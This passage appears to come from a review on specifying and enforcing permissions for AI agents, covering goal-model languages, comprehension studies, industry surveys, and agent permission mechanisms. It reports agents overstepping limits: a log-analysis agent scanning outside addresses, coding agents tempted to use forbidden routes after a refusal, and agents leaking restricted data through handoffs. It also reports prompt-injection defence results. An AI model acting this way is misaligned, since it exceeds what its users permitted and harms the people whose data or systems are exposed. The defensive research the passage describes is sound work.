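Clearer symbols may not make a diagram easier to interpret if there is a key next to it. Santos, Gralha and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Semantic Transparency on Understanding and Reviewing Social Goal Models*, gave 57 people, nearly all new to i*, a seven-minute video tutorial and a diagram with a key. Some saw the standard symbols and others saw the clearest ones from the earlier experiments. To answer a question about the diagram, participants had to find the relevant elements. They found 72% of them with the standard symbols and 68% with the new ones, which isn't a statistically significant difference.

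Santos and colleagues conclude from eye-tracking that the new symbols took less visual effort, but the evidence is mixed. With the new symbols, people looked at the key less often when answering the question but more often in a second task, reviewing a diagram. The paper also reports about 48 eye movements overall for the standard symbols but 165 to the key alone, so one of these totals must be wrong.

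The results of the review task are more worrying for anyone who wants a manager to approve a permission model. The researchers planted defects in a diagram and asked participants to describe any they found. On average, participants found 5% of the defects with the standard symbols and 7% with the new ones. Only 9 of the 42 people with usable results found any, although they spent an average of more than four minutes looking.

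Santos and colleagues didn't tell the participants what kind of defect to look for. The planted defects broke the grammar of i*, so an editing program could catch them. An excessive permission is usually grammatical, but someone who knows what the trip requires might notice it more easily than a beginner notices a misplaced link. The 5% is therefore not an estimate of how many bad permissions a reviewer would catch, though it does suggest that a short tutorial and a key don't make a newcomer a useful reviewer.

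### The Trento comparisons

The University of Trento's *eRISE Challenge* tested whether security methods work for people who didn't design them. The designers of each method taught it to groups of students and professionals, who applied it to a case from industry. The designers then judged whether each group had followed the method, and experts on the case judged the quality of the results.

The first round, in 2011, involved 36 professionals and 13 students, and SI* was one of the five methods. Labunets (2016), in *Security Risk Assessment Methods*, treats this round as a pilot and draws lessons from it. Some professionals thought they recognised the case and handed in security measures they already knew. Other groups decided that their assigned method wasn't working and used a familiar one instead. In later rounds, groups had to explain how their method had led to their results.

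The 2012 round had 40 participants in 15 groups and tested five methods, including Mouratidis's Secure Tropos but not SI*. The experts rated proposed security measures from 1 (unclear) to 4 (valuable). The median was 4 for groups using SREP, which records its analysis in text and tables, and 3 for the others. With about three groups per method, this difference could easily be due to chance.

Participants' opinions of the methods differed more clearly. They preferred methods that start from threats over Secure Tropos, which starts from goals, mainly because the threat-based methods made it clear what to do next. Some participants liked the diagrams in Secure Tropos, but this didn't make up for a process they found ambiguous. A goal language for agent permissions would need clear instructions for using it as well as clear definitions.

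*An Experimental Comparison of Two Risk-Based Security Methods* (Labunets, Massacci and colleagues, 2013) then compared SREP with CORAS, which represents threats and countermeasures in diagrams. Groups drawn from 28 master's students used both methods on four security tasks for an electricity network. They identified about 50% more threats with CORAS and about 20% more good security measures with SREP, although the paper is inconsistent about whether the difference in security measures was statistically significant.

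In the next experiment, 29 students worked alone with CORAS and a different text-based method. There was no significant difference in either threats or security measures, so the result doesn't support using pictures to imagine what could go wrong and text to write the rules. The students still strongly preferred the diagrams.

None of the methods in these later experiments records who gave a permission to whom. Finding a threat is also a different skill from stating a permission. An analyst may realise that a hotel could misuse Dana's passport number and still write a rule that lets the hotel agent receive it.

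### Tables and diagrams for reviewers

One or two specialists may write a permission model, but many more people will have to understand it. In *Model Comprehension for Security Risk Assessment*, Labunets, Massacci and colleagues tested comprehension by asking two groups of 69 and 83 students questions about security risks, presented either in a table or in a CORAS diagram. The students extracted correct information more reliably from tables than from diagrams when the questions were simple, and sometimes when they were complex.

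The researchers measured a question's complexity by adding up the number of clues it contains, relationships the reader has to follow, and judgments the reader has to make. For example, the question "What is the highest amount that an agent working for the assistant can pay to a hotel?" has two clues (the assistant and a hotel), two relationships (working for and paying to) and one judgment (the highest), for a total of five.

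In *Graphical vs. Tabular Notations for Risk Models*, Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi (2017) tested 61 professionals with an average of nine years' work experience. They compared three notations: a table, a CORAS diagram with icons, and a plainer diagram with a text label on each element naming its type. About one in seven of the items participants gave as answers was wrong with the table or the labelled diagram, compared with about three in seven with the icon diagram. The questions had complexity scores from two to five, and complexity made no difference to the results.

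The table was also better than both diagrams for finding all the correct items, which matters most for permissions. If five agents can read Dana's passport number and a reviewer lists only four of them, every agent on the list is correct, but the fifth agent's access goes unnoticed.

These were models of risks, without goals or refinements. Labunets and colleagues also describe two experiments with languages closer to SI*. Sharafi and colleagues compared Tropos diagrams with structured text and found no difference in accuracy. Readers took considerably longer with the diagrams but preferred them. Matulevičius asked 28 graduate students simple questions about three kinds of security model. The students understood business process diagrams best, and they understood Secure Tropos about as well as misuse cases, which describe how an attacker might abuse a system.

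A team can use more than one format. The SI* solver can list every permission it derives, so an analyst could work with the diagram and give the reviewer a table of agents, actions and data. The assistant's accidental permission to move Dana's meeting would have its own line in the table, but a reviewer using the diagram would have to infer it from a refinement link. The comprehension experiments make this idea promising, but they didn't test it.

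### Language models as authors

A language model could write the first draft, so that Dana or her employer would only have to review it. *ArgRE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafts requirements and organises them into a KAOS goal model. It uses several language-model agents, each representing one quality, such as safety or efficiency. One agent might propose half a second for checking an autonomous car's sensor data, while another would limit the check to 30 milliseconds.

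The agents make proposals, criticise them and offer refined versions. The system records each of these as an argument. A criticism attacks a proposal, and a refined version attacks both the original proposal and the criticism. The system accepts an argument if every argument that attacks it is itself attacked by an accepted argument, so it always accepts an argument that nothing attacks.

This produces a clear record of the debate, which would be useful for accountability. But if these are the only attacks, the system always accepts the last argument in an exchange. Suppose one agent proposes that the assistant may keep Dana's passport number, a second objects on privacy grounds, and the first replies that it will keep the number "securely". The reply attacks the objection and nothing attacks the reply, so the system accepts the reply without testing whether it answers the objection. The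 system can also use a language model to find other conflicts between arguments, but the result then depends on that model's judgment.

Cheng and colleagues ran the system 30 times on five cases. Its main scores are encouraging, but none of them is a rate of modelling errors:

| Measure | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of meaning to the intended requirements | 94.9% | Whether a small change of wording reversed a rule |
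| Compliance coverage | 84.7%, against about 48% for other systems | Whether the requirements are right for this user |
| Independent ratings of how well the system justified its decisions | 4.32, against 3.07 without formal argumentation | Whether the justified decision was correct |
| Average completeness of the record behind a decision | 40.9% | Who or what was responsible for the rest |

The first measure, BERTScore, uses a language model to compare texts. "The assistant may send the passport number to the hotel" and "The assistant may not send the passport number to the hotel" share nearly all their words and can get a high score, although one permits what the other forbids. For permissions, a more useful measure would be how often the draft contains a wrong part, an invented grant or a missing prohibition.

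Cheng and colleagues chose KAOS over i* because it has a stricter hierarchy of goals and formal links that software can check. These checks can find a broken hierarchy, but a well-formed one would pass even if it included moving Dana's meeting as part of booking her flight. The study didn't involve SI* or STS-ml, so it doesn't show how well a language model can distinguish a duty from a permission.

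Connecting a language model to a solver could help, because the solver would catch many inconsistencies in the draft. But a language model told to fix all errors could add dozens of missing permissions in a minute and produce a consistent specification that nobody had agreed to. It would be safer to let the model fix the grammar by itself but require Dana's consent for each new permission.

### A trial that would test permission specifications

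These experiments tested whether people could name symbols, draw models, find threats and answer questions, but not whether the resulting specification would allow the right actions. A direct test would have people specify an agent's permissions as a goal model in a language such as SI* or STS-ml, in an executable policy language, or in plain text.

Each participant would get a short description of a case like Dana's trip, with some important details left out. They could question someone playing Dana, who would answer from a fixed list. The questions are worth recording, because one of the main arguments for goal models is that drawing them makes people notice what they don't know. If people who draw a diagram ask about the hotel's subcontractors and people who write text don't, that is an advantage of diagrams, even if both groups are equally good at writing rules.

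The researchers would then run every specification against the same list of attempted actions, which participants wouldn't see in advance. For example:

| Attempted action | Correct decision | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Read next month's calendar to find the dates | Allow | Basic access |
| Delete Thursday's meeting | Block | Reading versus changing |
| Pay 540 euros for a flight | Allow | The spending limit |
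| Then pay 90 euros for luggage on that flight | Block | Whether the limit covers the total |
| Send the passport number to the airline | Allow | A permitted recipient |
| Send the completed passenger form to the hotel agent | Block | Information copied into a new document |

Dana would have to settle the correct decisions beforehand, including whether her 600 euros cover luggage. Let $A$ be the actions she wants to allow, $B$ the actions she wants to block, and $S$ the actions that the specification allows. The two scores are then

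$$\text{wrongly allowed} = \frac{|S \cap B|}{|B|}, \qquad \text{wrongly blocked} = \frac{|A \setminus S|}{|A|}.$$

Both measures are necessary, since a specification that blocks everything scores perfectly on the first and as badly as possible on the second. The researchers should also report the most harmful mistakes separately, because an average would hide the difference between leaking a passport number and reading one calendar entry too many.

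Some errors will come from the format rather than the person using it. SI*, for instance, can't add up payments, so even an expert's model would probably allow the luggage. An expert should therefore write the best possible specification in each format. The expert's remaining errors would show the format's limits, and the gap between the expert's score and a participant's would show how hard the format is to use.

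Plain text also has to be interpreted before it can allow or block an action. If a language model does this, an error could come from either the writer or the model. Running several language models on the same text would at least show which sentences they interpret differently. The goal models would need a fixed translation into tool calls for the same reason, since a programmer translating them by hand might correct the writer's errors without reporting them.

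The trial would have to be fairly large. In the reading task by Santos and colleagues, the standard deviation of participants' precision scores was about 30 percentage points. If error rates for permissions vary as much, the trial would need separate groups of about 140 people per format to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference, or about 35 per format for a twenty-point difference. Fewer people would be enough if each person used all three formats on different cases in varying order.

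In a second part, new participants would review finished specifications, some with an excessive permission deliberately included. Participants given a goal model could see the diagram, a table of the permissions derived from it, or both. This would test whether the advantage of tables for risks also holds for permissions. The researchers should also count false alarms, because a reviewer who objects to every line will find every planted mistake.

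Language models could do both parts under the same scoring rules. Each model should draft every specification several times, since its answers vary. People should then review some of the drafts without knowing who or what wrote them. Comparing the scores before and after review would show how many of the model's mistakes people catch.

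## Surveys of research and of industrial use

A good result in such a trial would make little difference if agent developers didn't want to draw goal models. Researchers have developed these languages for three decades, but few companies use them in a form that software could check, and studies of how people build agents hardly mention them.

### What researchers have tested

*Goal-oriented requirements engineering* (Horkoff, Aydemir and colleagues, 2017) classified 246 of the field's most cited papers. It found many new ideas with few citations, while a few authors and papers attracted most of the attention. Case studies and papers building on earlier work had become slightly more common. The team included Giorgini, Mylopoulos and Paja, who helped to design SI* or STS-ml, so the assessment comes from within the field.

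Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues (2017), in *Does Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering Achieve Its Goal?*, reviewed the same 246 papers to see how closely the research engaged with industry. According to Chuniversiteit's *Does goal-oriented requirements engineering achieve its goal?*, a summary of the study, 120 of the papers described case studies, and 100 of these (83.3%) were done in artificial conditions rather than in a real project. The purpose of 92 of the 120 (76.7%) was to find out whether a new approach was feasible, and only the other 28 examined whether an existing one was useful.

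About half of the cases originated in practice, but most studies didn't ask practitioners for feedback, and 86% of the papers had no author from a company or an applied research institute. Many researchers must therefore have taken a real problem and worked on it at their desks, as the SI* team did with SET.

These percentages may understate industrial work. Horkoff and colleagues left out workshop papers and anything with fewer than three citations by December 2015, and an engineer's report on a company project is quite likely to be a workshop paper or to have few citations. Few of the influential papers tried to find out whether goal models work in companies, so the percentages aren't evidence that they fail there.

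Research has since shifted further towards new proposals. Jambo, Mendonça and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, classified 71 studies from 2021 to 2025. Of these, 41 (58%) proposed new approaches, 10 evaluated existing methods or tools, and 9 applied goal models to a system. In an earlier review of papers from 2016 to 2020, only 27% proposed new approaches. The share improving existing methods fell from 32% to 11% between the two reviews. Someone choosing a language for agent permissions therefore has more candidates than before, but not much more evidence for choosing among them.

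The languages have been used on serious problems, including flight software for small satellites, railway systems and earthquake alerts. Jambo and colleagues probably missed some studies, because they searched for the phrase "goal model" and didn't search the i* workshop separately. The evaluations they found report familiar obstacles, such as a steep learning curve and diagrams that are hard to understand.

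### What companies write down

*Status Quo in Requirements Engineering* (Wagner, Méndez Fernández and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 228 organisations in ten countries and gives the best picture of ordinary practice. It asked how each organisation documented what its software should do, and respondents could choose several answers. "Structured text" means text that follows a template, "semi-formal" means a standard kind of diagram, and "formal" means a notation with mathematical semantics.

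| What the organisation documents | Free text | Structured text | Semi-formal | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of requirements | 42% | 35% | 8% | 12% |
| Use cases | 31% | 30% | 39% | 10% |
| Business processes | 38% | 20% | 23% | 15% |
| Data models | 16% | 14% | 33% | 18% |
| Goal models | 26% | 14% | 6% | 5% |

Wagner and colleagues had expected to find semi-formal and formal goal models in regular use, but dropped both expectations after seeing the survey answers. At most 11% of organisations used either kind. Since 39% drew use cases and 33% drew data models, a general dislike of diagrams doesn't explain the low figures.

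"Staff can book trips without help from the travel office" is a good free-text goal, but a solver can't derive a permission from it.

Mavin and colleagues also sent a questionnaire to 46 requirements practitioners they knew. About two-thirds of respondents had heard of the formal approaches, but few used them. Those with experience of them saw benefits but worried about the extra work and about large models. The others mostly mentioned barriers to adoption or said they had no need for such a method.

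People who know requirements researchers are more likely than most to have heard of their research. *Teaching Model-based Requirements Engineering to Industry Professionals* (2021) reports that goal models were completely unknown to the people on its courses. The trainers considered this an advantage because participants came with an open mind.

### Three years at Huawei

The best-documented attempt to introduce a goal language in a large company was at Huawei. *Improving Requirements Engineering through Goal-oriented Models and Tools* (Ponsard and Darimont, 2017) describes how the telecommunications company made contact with researchers at a conference in 2013 and chose KAOS and a commercial editor, Objectiver. Training followed at research sites across China. By the end of 2016, the company had a web-based version of the editor that several people could use at once and that was linked to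 its other development tools.

Huawei soon found the complete language too complicated. KAOS connects four models, which cover goals, the objects they refer to, the agents responsible for them and the operations those agents perform. The company kept the goals and responsibilities and dropped the other two. It already had a way of modelling objects, and it preferred to describe operations through examples in a fixed format. For Dana's assistant, two such examples might be:

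```
Given Dana has approved a fare of 540 euros
When the assistant asks to pay 540 euros for that fare
Then the payment service accepts the payment

Given Dana has approved a fare of 540 euros
When the assistant asks to pay 590 euros for that fare
Then the payment service refuses the payment
```

Dana could check these without training, and a program can run them as automatic tests. But they cover only two payments, whereas a KAOS precondition covers every payment. Huawei's simplification removed the model of operations, and with it required preconditions, the part of KAOS closest to a permission. That was sensible because Huawei wanted better requirements and tests, but it makes the simplified version a poor template for restricting an agent.

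Ponsard and Darimont report a few pilot projects and fewer than 30 active users, at a company with more than 75,000 people in research and development. They say it was too early to measure gains in quality or productivity, and they expected a wider rollout during 2017. The low number of users is more credible because Darimont worked for the company that makes Objectiver and so had a reason to present the project favourably. The programme is good evidence that a large company found KAOS worth several years of effort, but it isn't evidence that KAOS improved the company's software.

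### Standards and their use

Two standards include goal concepts. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, publishes GRL as part of its Recommendation Z.151, which combines it with a notation for scenarios. ArchiMate, from the industry consortium The Open Group, is a notation for showing how a company's business, software and hardware fit together. Since 2012 it has included concepts such as stakeholder, driver, goal and requirement.

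A standard gives a language a stable definition that different editing programs can share, which is especially useful now that i* has split into many dialects. The existence of a standard doesn't show that anyone draws the diagrams, because companies are free to ignore both standards.

Huawei, which makes telecommunications equipment, chose KAOS even though GRL, unlike KAOS, was already a telecommunications standard, so being a standard evidently wasn't enough to decide the choice. Ponsard and Darimont list GRL among the available methods and explain that the maturity of the software tools was a key consideration, though Darimont's commercial interest may have influenced that explanation.

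ArchiMate has brought goal concepts to people who don't read research on i*. Engelsman and Wieringa laid part of the groundwork in *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering and Enterprise Architecture*, where they tried techniques from KAOS, i*, Tropos and other sources in two case studies. They wanted to trace each part of a company's architecture to a business goal, which companies rarely manage in practice. Their work concerned ARMOR, whose concepts confused many of the experts in the later experiment.

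The number of ArchiMate users wouldn't show how many people model goals, because an architect can use ArchiMate to draw only applications and servers. ArchiMate's goal concepts also don't include ownership or delegation of permission. A company that uses ArchiMate could record why it wants a travel assistant, but would need another language to specify whose calendar the assistant may read.

### What builders of agents do

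Research on building agents has mostly concerned other things. Ge and colleagues sorted 355 papers by stage of development, with some papers counting towards several stages:

| Stage | Papers |
|---|---|
| Testing and assurance | 215 |
| Architecture and design | 127 |
| Implementation and integration | 76 |
| Maintenance and evolution | 49 |
| Requirements | 26 |

Only 11 of the 355 were about requirements alone. The main collection leaves out more than 1,000 relevant preprints for which Ge and colleagues found no evidence of publication, so it may lack recent work on requirements. It also covers only what researchers publish, which may differ from what builders do.

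Goal models and security models appear in the requirements chapter as background, to explain ideas such as refinement and delegation. None of the studies that Ge and colleagues chose to represent the field uses either kind of model to specify an agent. The researchers in those studies interview future users, have a language model ask clarifying questions, work backwards from possible harms, or turn professional standards into instructions.

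A permission can go unimplemented even when people ask for it. Axetorn and colleagues interviewed six employees about a chatbot for a personnel department and turned their worries into requirements. Employees worried about unreliable answers, so the researchers required the chatbot to cite its sources and decline to answer when it had none, and they built this into the prototype. The requirements also covered security concerns, but the researchers postponed the safeguards specific to the organisation.

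Ge and colleagues find that the studies provide detailed ways to enforce existing requirements but much less help with deriving them. Goal models could provide that help.

*Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents* (Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on practice. The researchers interviewed 36 people who help set requirements for agents, for 60 to 90 minutes each. Of these, 26 were software developers, and 15 worked in teams of at most three people. Twenty-two worked in Europe and the rest in North America. From the interviews, the researchers built a theory called Behavioral Agent Requirement Discovery (BARD), in which teams repeat a cycle of four phases. The last column applies BARD to an imaginary team building Dana's assistant.

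| Phase | What teams do | Dana's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Start from a vague need and decide which parts need an agent | An agent looks for flights, and ordinary code files the expense claim |
| Build | Write the system prompt and choose the model and tools | The prompt includes a limit of 600 euros |
| Evaluate | Run the agent repeatedly on test cases and show the client the results | The assistant keeps to the limit in 98 of 100 trial bookings |
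| Discover | Turn failures into new requirements | The two failures involved luggage fees, so the team adds a rule about them |

The system prompt, which contains the language model's standing instructions, often replaces a separate specification. Participants disagreed about what it was, with one calling it a requirements decision and another a technical tweak. Cannavale and colleagues recommend keeping versions of it and reviewing it with the people whose needs it describes.

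Discovering requirements by watching the agent is reasonable when the requirement is "give helpful answers", because nobody can write down every good answer in advance. It works much less well for permissions. One participant described trying to reduce failures to a level the client would accept. Dana might accept two dull hotel suggestions in a hundred, but not two leaks of her passport number.

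Another participant's log-analysis agent took its role as an "analyst" too literally and started writing scripts to scan internet addresses outside the company. The participant proposed rewriting the system prompt. That might help, but the agent was missing a permission rule, and a firewall rule would block the scan however the agent interpreted its role.

Cannavale and colleagues describe outputs including prompts, prototypes, test sets and tables that separate agent work from ordinary software, but no goal models. They encouraged participants to describe their work in their own words and don't report asking specifically about goal models, so they may have missed an occasional user of them. They also didn't inspect participants' prompts or tests. They expect the theory to fit less well in heavily regulated fields, which are the most likely to need a careful permission specification.

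Not every project goes through repeated testing and revision. One participant on a small, well-defined project wrote a simple specification at the start, and it remained adequate. Some participants also reported that legal compliance can block a requirement before testing begins. Builders can therefore set some limits in advance when the task is narrow or the law requires it.

Cannavale and colleagues set KAOS and Tropos aside because they believe these methods assume a rational agent whose reasoning an engineer has written by hand. Their objection, like Yu and Zhao's, applies to modelling an agent's plan but not to limiting which tools it may use, and some of the requirements in the interviews were such limits.

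### Why so few people use goal models

The best-supported explanation for the limited industrial use of goal models is the effort they take. *A Practical Approach to Goal Modelling for Time-Constrained Projects* (Boness, Bartsch and colleagues, 2005) argued that teams under time pressure can't get the benefits of goal models because the diagrams take too long to draw and are hard to read. It proposed a lighter version of KAOS. Huawei independently cut KAOS down a decade later, and the practitioners who responded to Mavin and colleagues' survey complained about the extra work.

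Language models can now draft goal models with little human effort, and Jambo and colleagues found growing interest in using them this way. They also found few studies of how to check the drafts, which must be checked if a solver is going to derive permissions from them. Reusing a goal model may save more work than automating the draft. An employer could model its travel assistant once for thousands of employees and let each of them fill in a spending limit. Reuse saves less if the team keeps changing the agent's tools, since somebody then has to keep the goal model up to date.

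The concepts are also unclear. Practitioners who answered the questionnaire didn't agree on what a goal is, and even experts often misuse refinement. Applying the languages to agents doesn't make the concepts clearer, and mistakes matter more when a solver derives permissions from the model. A simpler language would help, but it would have to keep different parts from those Huawei kept. It would need owners, grants and prohibitions, but could drop qualities and drivers.

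Many practitioners see no need for a formal goal model. Wagner and colleagues suggest that ordinary text is enough in many projects because it only has to remind people to talk to each other. This explanation is convincing for a team that shares an office, but much less so for an agent that books a flight while the person who wrote its instructions is asleep. Agents therefore strengthen the case for writing limits down precisely, though not necessarily in a goal model. The teams in the BARD interviews seem to think that a prompt and a set of tests are enough, and they may not change their view until they have a serious failure.

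The lack of a link to enforcement is harder to assess. It isn't among the reasons Chuniversiteit reports from the questionnaire, so its past role is partly a guess. It does fit Huawei's priorities, since the company put a lot of effort into connecting goals to tests and other tools. In a conventional project, programmers have to turn the requirements into code anyway, so a formal model can look like duplicate work. With a tool-using agent, nobody writes code for each step, but an enforcement point still needs rules.

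A goal model that produced an agent's permission rules would save work instead of adding to it. The existing prototypes don't get that far, because somebody still has to fill in many of the limits by hand. Teams can also now write the rules directly in a policy language, so a goal model would be worth the extra step only if it revealed rules they would otherwise have missed.

*Status Quo in Requirements Engineering* leaves open whether the methods are at fault or practitioners don't know enough about them. Lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because most respondents to Mavin and colleagues' survey knew of the methods and still didn't use them. Huawei was still at the pilot stage after three years, despite training courses, a customised editor and support from management.

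## Permission mechanisms in current agent systems and where they fail

Developers who don't use goal models limit their agents with written instructions, tool lists, access tokens, policies that software checks at each call, and signed capabilities whose permissions narrow as agents pass them on. Researchers have measured some of the ways these mechanisms fail.

Surapani and colleagues arrange authority in five layers: the user, the company that runs the agent, the main agent, its sub-agents and the tools. A system can enforce permissions almost anywhere between the main agent and a tool. A check near the language model has access to the task, but the agent may be able to bypass it. A check near the tool is hard to bypass, but often the only information it receives is a valid credential. For example, Dana's payment service can reliably refuse a payment but may have no record of what the payment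 is for.

### Instruction files

Coding agents provide the best evidence of what developers write to configure agents, because many projects publish their configuration files with their code. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026) found 2,926 repositories with configuration files for Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Gemini or Codex, and kept 2,853 after removing empty and irrelevant files. Of these, 90.6% had a context file, which is ordinary text that the agent loads in each session. Settings files, which can contain permission rules, were common only among Gemini users.

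These figures don't show how many developers restrict their agents, because Galster and colleagues didn't analyse the permission rules and developers can keep settings outside the repository. A larger collection, *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* by Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026), covers 4,738 repositories and would let researchers study the rules directly.

*Agent READMEs* (2025) found security instructions in only 14.8% of context files. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) examined how many such instructions Claude Code's built-in controls could enforce. These controls include permission rules that allow an action, deny it or ask the user first, and a sandbox that restricts access to files and networks. A language model identified 870 security rules in 481 context files, and only about 4% to 16% of them had a matching control, depending on how exact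 the match had to be.

Claude Code can block a particular command, but it has no built-in control for "never put customer secrets in logs", which requires judging what counts as a secret. Similarly, Dana could turn "don't delete meetings" into a deny rule, but not "use my calendar only to find travel dates". Both instructions look equally firm, and she has no way to tell which one the software will enforce. Yan's method missed about a third of the security rules. It also didn't count controls that need extra code, so developers could enforce more than 16% with some programming.

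*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compares a rules file with a gate, an ordinary program that blocks forbidden requests. Three coding agents worked on tasks that tempted them to break a rule, for example by using a forbidden route after a service had refused a request. In 90 trials with the gate, the agents tried to break a rule five times, three times without the rules file and twice with it, and the gate blocked every attempt. Because of a script error, Dhuri never tested the rules file alone on three of the four kinds of temptation, so the study provides little evidence of how much the file helps.

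The study also unintentionally showed how instructions in a text file can conflict. One line told agents to protect against duplicate requests, and another told them to do exactly what the task asked. Codex CLI, one of four agents in this part of the study, followed the first line even where the task hadn't asked for such protection, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. Requirements engineers look for such conflicts before a system is built, but a text file has no built-in check for them. SI* and STS-ml would also have missed this conflict, because neither line concerns a permission.

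### Access tokens and what products check

An access token lets an agent use a service without the user's password. Under OAuth, the usual standard, the user signs in and agrees to certain scopes, such as reading their calendar. An authorization server then issues a token with those scopes and an expiry time. The agent attaches the token to each call, and the calendar service checks it.

Scopes are crude, but newer credentials can be more precise. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests can describe a single transaction. In an example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), Alice signs a credential that lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times.

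Several current products have useful controls but leave important checks to the developer. The table combines findings from Surapani and colleagues with those of two audits, *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) and *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026).

| Product or standard | What it provides | What it leaves out by default |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Agents | Limits on which groups of actions an agent can use | The user and task behind a call |
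| Google Vertex AI Agent Builder | OAuth credentials tied to individual tools | The same |
| Microsoft Azure | An identity for the agent, with roles | The same |
| LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen | Ways to connect agents and tools | Any authorization outside the model |
| LlamaIndex | A list of tools and the format of their arguments | Whether the values in a call are authorized |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | A list of allowed actions and a restricted key | Whether this amount may go to this recipient |
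| Model Context Protocol | Short-lived tokens tied to one server | Narrowing authority from one agent to the next |

Dantuluri and Sundi tested the three frameworks in the fourth row, together with the Model Context Protocol, against eight requirements, such as traceable delegation, revocation and an audit log. The frameworks met none of them by default. The protocol fully met one, short-lived credentials, and partly met several others, although two tables in the paper are inconsistent on whether it covers revocation and audit.

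The researchers ran only LangGraph, with a script in place of the language model, and judged the other frameworks from their code or specification. They also work for a company that sells a product to fill this gap. The main finding is still credible because Mellafe Zuvic independently found the same lack of checks in LangGraph. Developers can add their own checks, so the findings apply to the frameworks' defaults, not to every system built with them.

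### Tracing one of Dana's payments

Policy languages let a developer write rules for individual calls. One of the most complete is part of AgentCap, a system described by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*. Suppose the assistant has found a flight for 540 euros, and Dana's employer has written this rule:

```
grant pay_flight {
  action: write
  resource: "dana/card"
  intent: [book_flight]
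  trust: >= 0.8
  requires: [read_calendar]
  ttl: 30s
  budget: 1
  bound_params: [payee]
}
```

The payment then goes through five steps.

1. The assistant proposes to pay 540 euros to the airline and declares the purpose "book_flight". The language model chooses this label, so it doesn't prove what the payment is for.
2. The policy engine, which is ordinary code, checks that the purpose is on the list, that the assistant's trust score is at least 0.8 and that it already has permission to read the calendar. It also checks for forbidden combinations of permissions.
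3. The engine checks where the payee came from. `bound_params` means that a trusted source, such as Dana's instructions, must support the payee. If the assistant found the airline only through a web search, the engine refuses. The employer can avoid this by supplying a trusted list of airlines.
4. If every check succeeds, the engine signs a token for one call within 30 seconds.
5. A gateway in front of the payment tool checks the token's signature, expiry and remaining budget, and whether anyone has revoked it. It also confirms that the right agent is using the token for the right action. Only then does it forward the call.

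This process doesn't check Dana's 600-euro limit, because the policy language has no field for an amount and `budget` counts calls. Mellafe Zuvic's ScopeGate does check the amount. It requires a permitted recipient, a sum between zero and a ceiling, and an identifier that guards against duplicates, and it denies anything the policy doesn't cover. But it checks each payment separately. If the assistant pays 540 euros for the flight and later 90 euros for luggage, both payments are below the ceiling, but their total of 630 euros exceeds Dana's limit.

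The trust score could also end the booking over one mistyped payee. Under AgentCap's default settings, an agent starts at 0.8, and a single refused request lowers its score to 0.56. Each normal action then closes 1% of the remaining gap to 1, so the assistant would need 79 normal actions before it could pay for anything under this rule.

Still, AgentCap works well against prompt injection. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 949 such attacks. With GPT-4o, attacks succeeded in 45.6% of cases without AgentCap and 5.1% with it. With GPT-5.4, the rate fell from 33.2% to zero. When there was no attack, AgentCap reduced the share of tasks completed by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. However, the researchers wrote their policies after reading the benchmark's tools and tasks, so unlike Dana's employer, they knew what users would ask for.

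### Capabilities that narrow

A capability is a credential that gives its holder one specific permission. When an AgentCap agent passes a capability to another agent, the new one must satisfy

$$a'=a,\quad r'=r,\quad b'\leq b,\quad e'\leq e,\quad d'<d.$$

Each new capability must keep its parent's action $a$ and resource $r$, can't increase the number of calls $b$ or the expiry time $e$, and must reduce the number of further delegations $d$. The last condition brings back the limit on delegation depth that SI* dropped in 2005. But because the resource can't change, an assistant with a capability for Dana's calendar can't give the hotel agent one for just two dates. The formula also compares each new capability only with its parent, so it allows an assistant with a budget of one call to give two sub-agents one call each.

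Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, narrows more of the permission. A scope contains resources $R$, action types $A$, classes of data $D$ and forbidden combinations $X$. A sub-agent keeps only the resources that both its parent's scope and its own role allow, and it takes on the forbidden combinations of both:

$$R_{\text{sub}} = R_{\text{parent}}\cap R_{\text{role}},\qquad X_{\text{sub}} = X_{\text{parent}}\cup X_{\text{role}}.$$

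Action types and data classes follow the same rule as resources, so a sub-agent can receive only the same permissions as its parent agent or fewer. It also inherits every combination of actions forbidden to its parent, and more can be added. For example, if Dana forbids the assistant to both read private files and write to strangers in the same session, the rule also applies to all its sub-agents.

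Muruaga tested the defence by inserting the attacker's tool call directly into each run, so the results did not depend on the model's own resistance. The rate of data theft fell from between 75% and 100% to zero in all four AgentDojo domains. Task completion fell by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. The proof that no forbidden combination can occur assumes that someone has listed every forbidden combination.

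Narrowing a permission also requires knowing how much of it an agent needs. *Aletheia* (2026) tests this for coding agents by removing a permission and running the task again. If the task still succeeds, the permission was probably unnecessary. The need-to-have property in SI* also checks whether a permission is necessary, but it accepts any permission that the analyst's diagram makes necessary, even when an experiment could show that the diagram is wrong.

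### Handoffs and shared limits

Some failures appear only when several agents work together. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) used ten language models to simulate companies in which agents with different roles pass work to each other. In one experiment, a person requested information through an agent that passed the request to a specialist agent with wider access. In 70 of 90 runs, the person received information they had no right to see. The specialist agent never asked what the requester was allowed to see, although it could have.

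The models seemed to distinguish sensitive data to some extent, but that doesn't replace checking who is asking. When the records concerned employees, the models never leaked salaries but gave the requester performance ratings in 21 of 30 runs.

Ma and colleagues then changed the handoff to carry the requester's verified permissions. In 20 new runs, no restricted information leaked and the requester always got a response. These runs used one model instead of ten, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but the improvement is large and the reason for it is clear.

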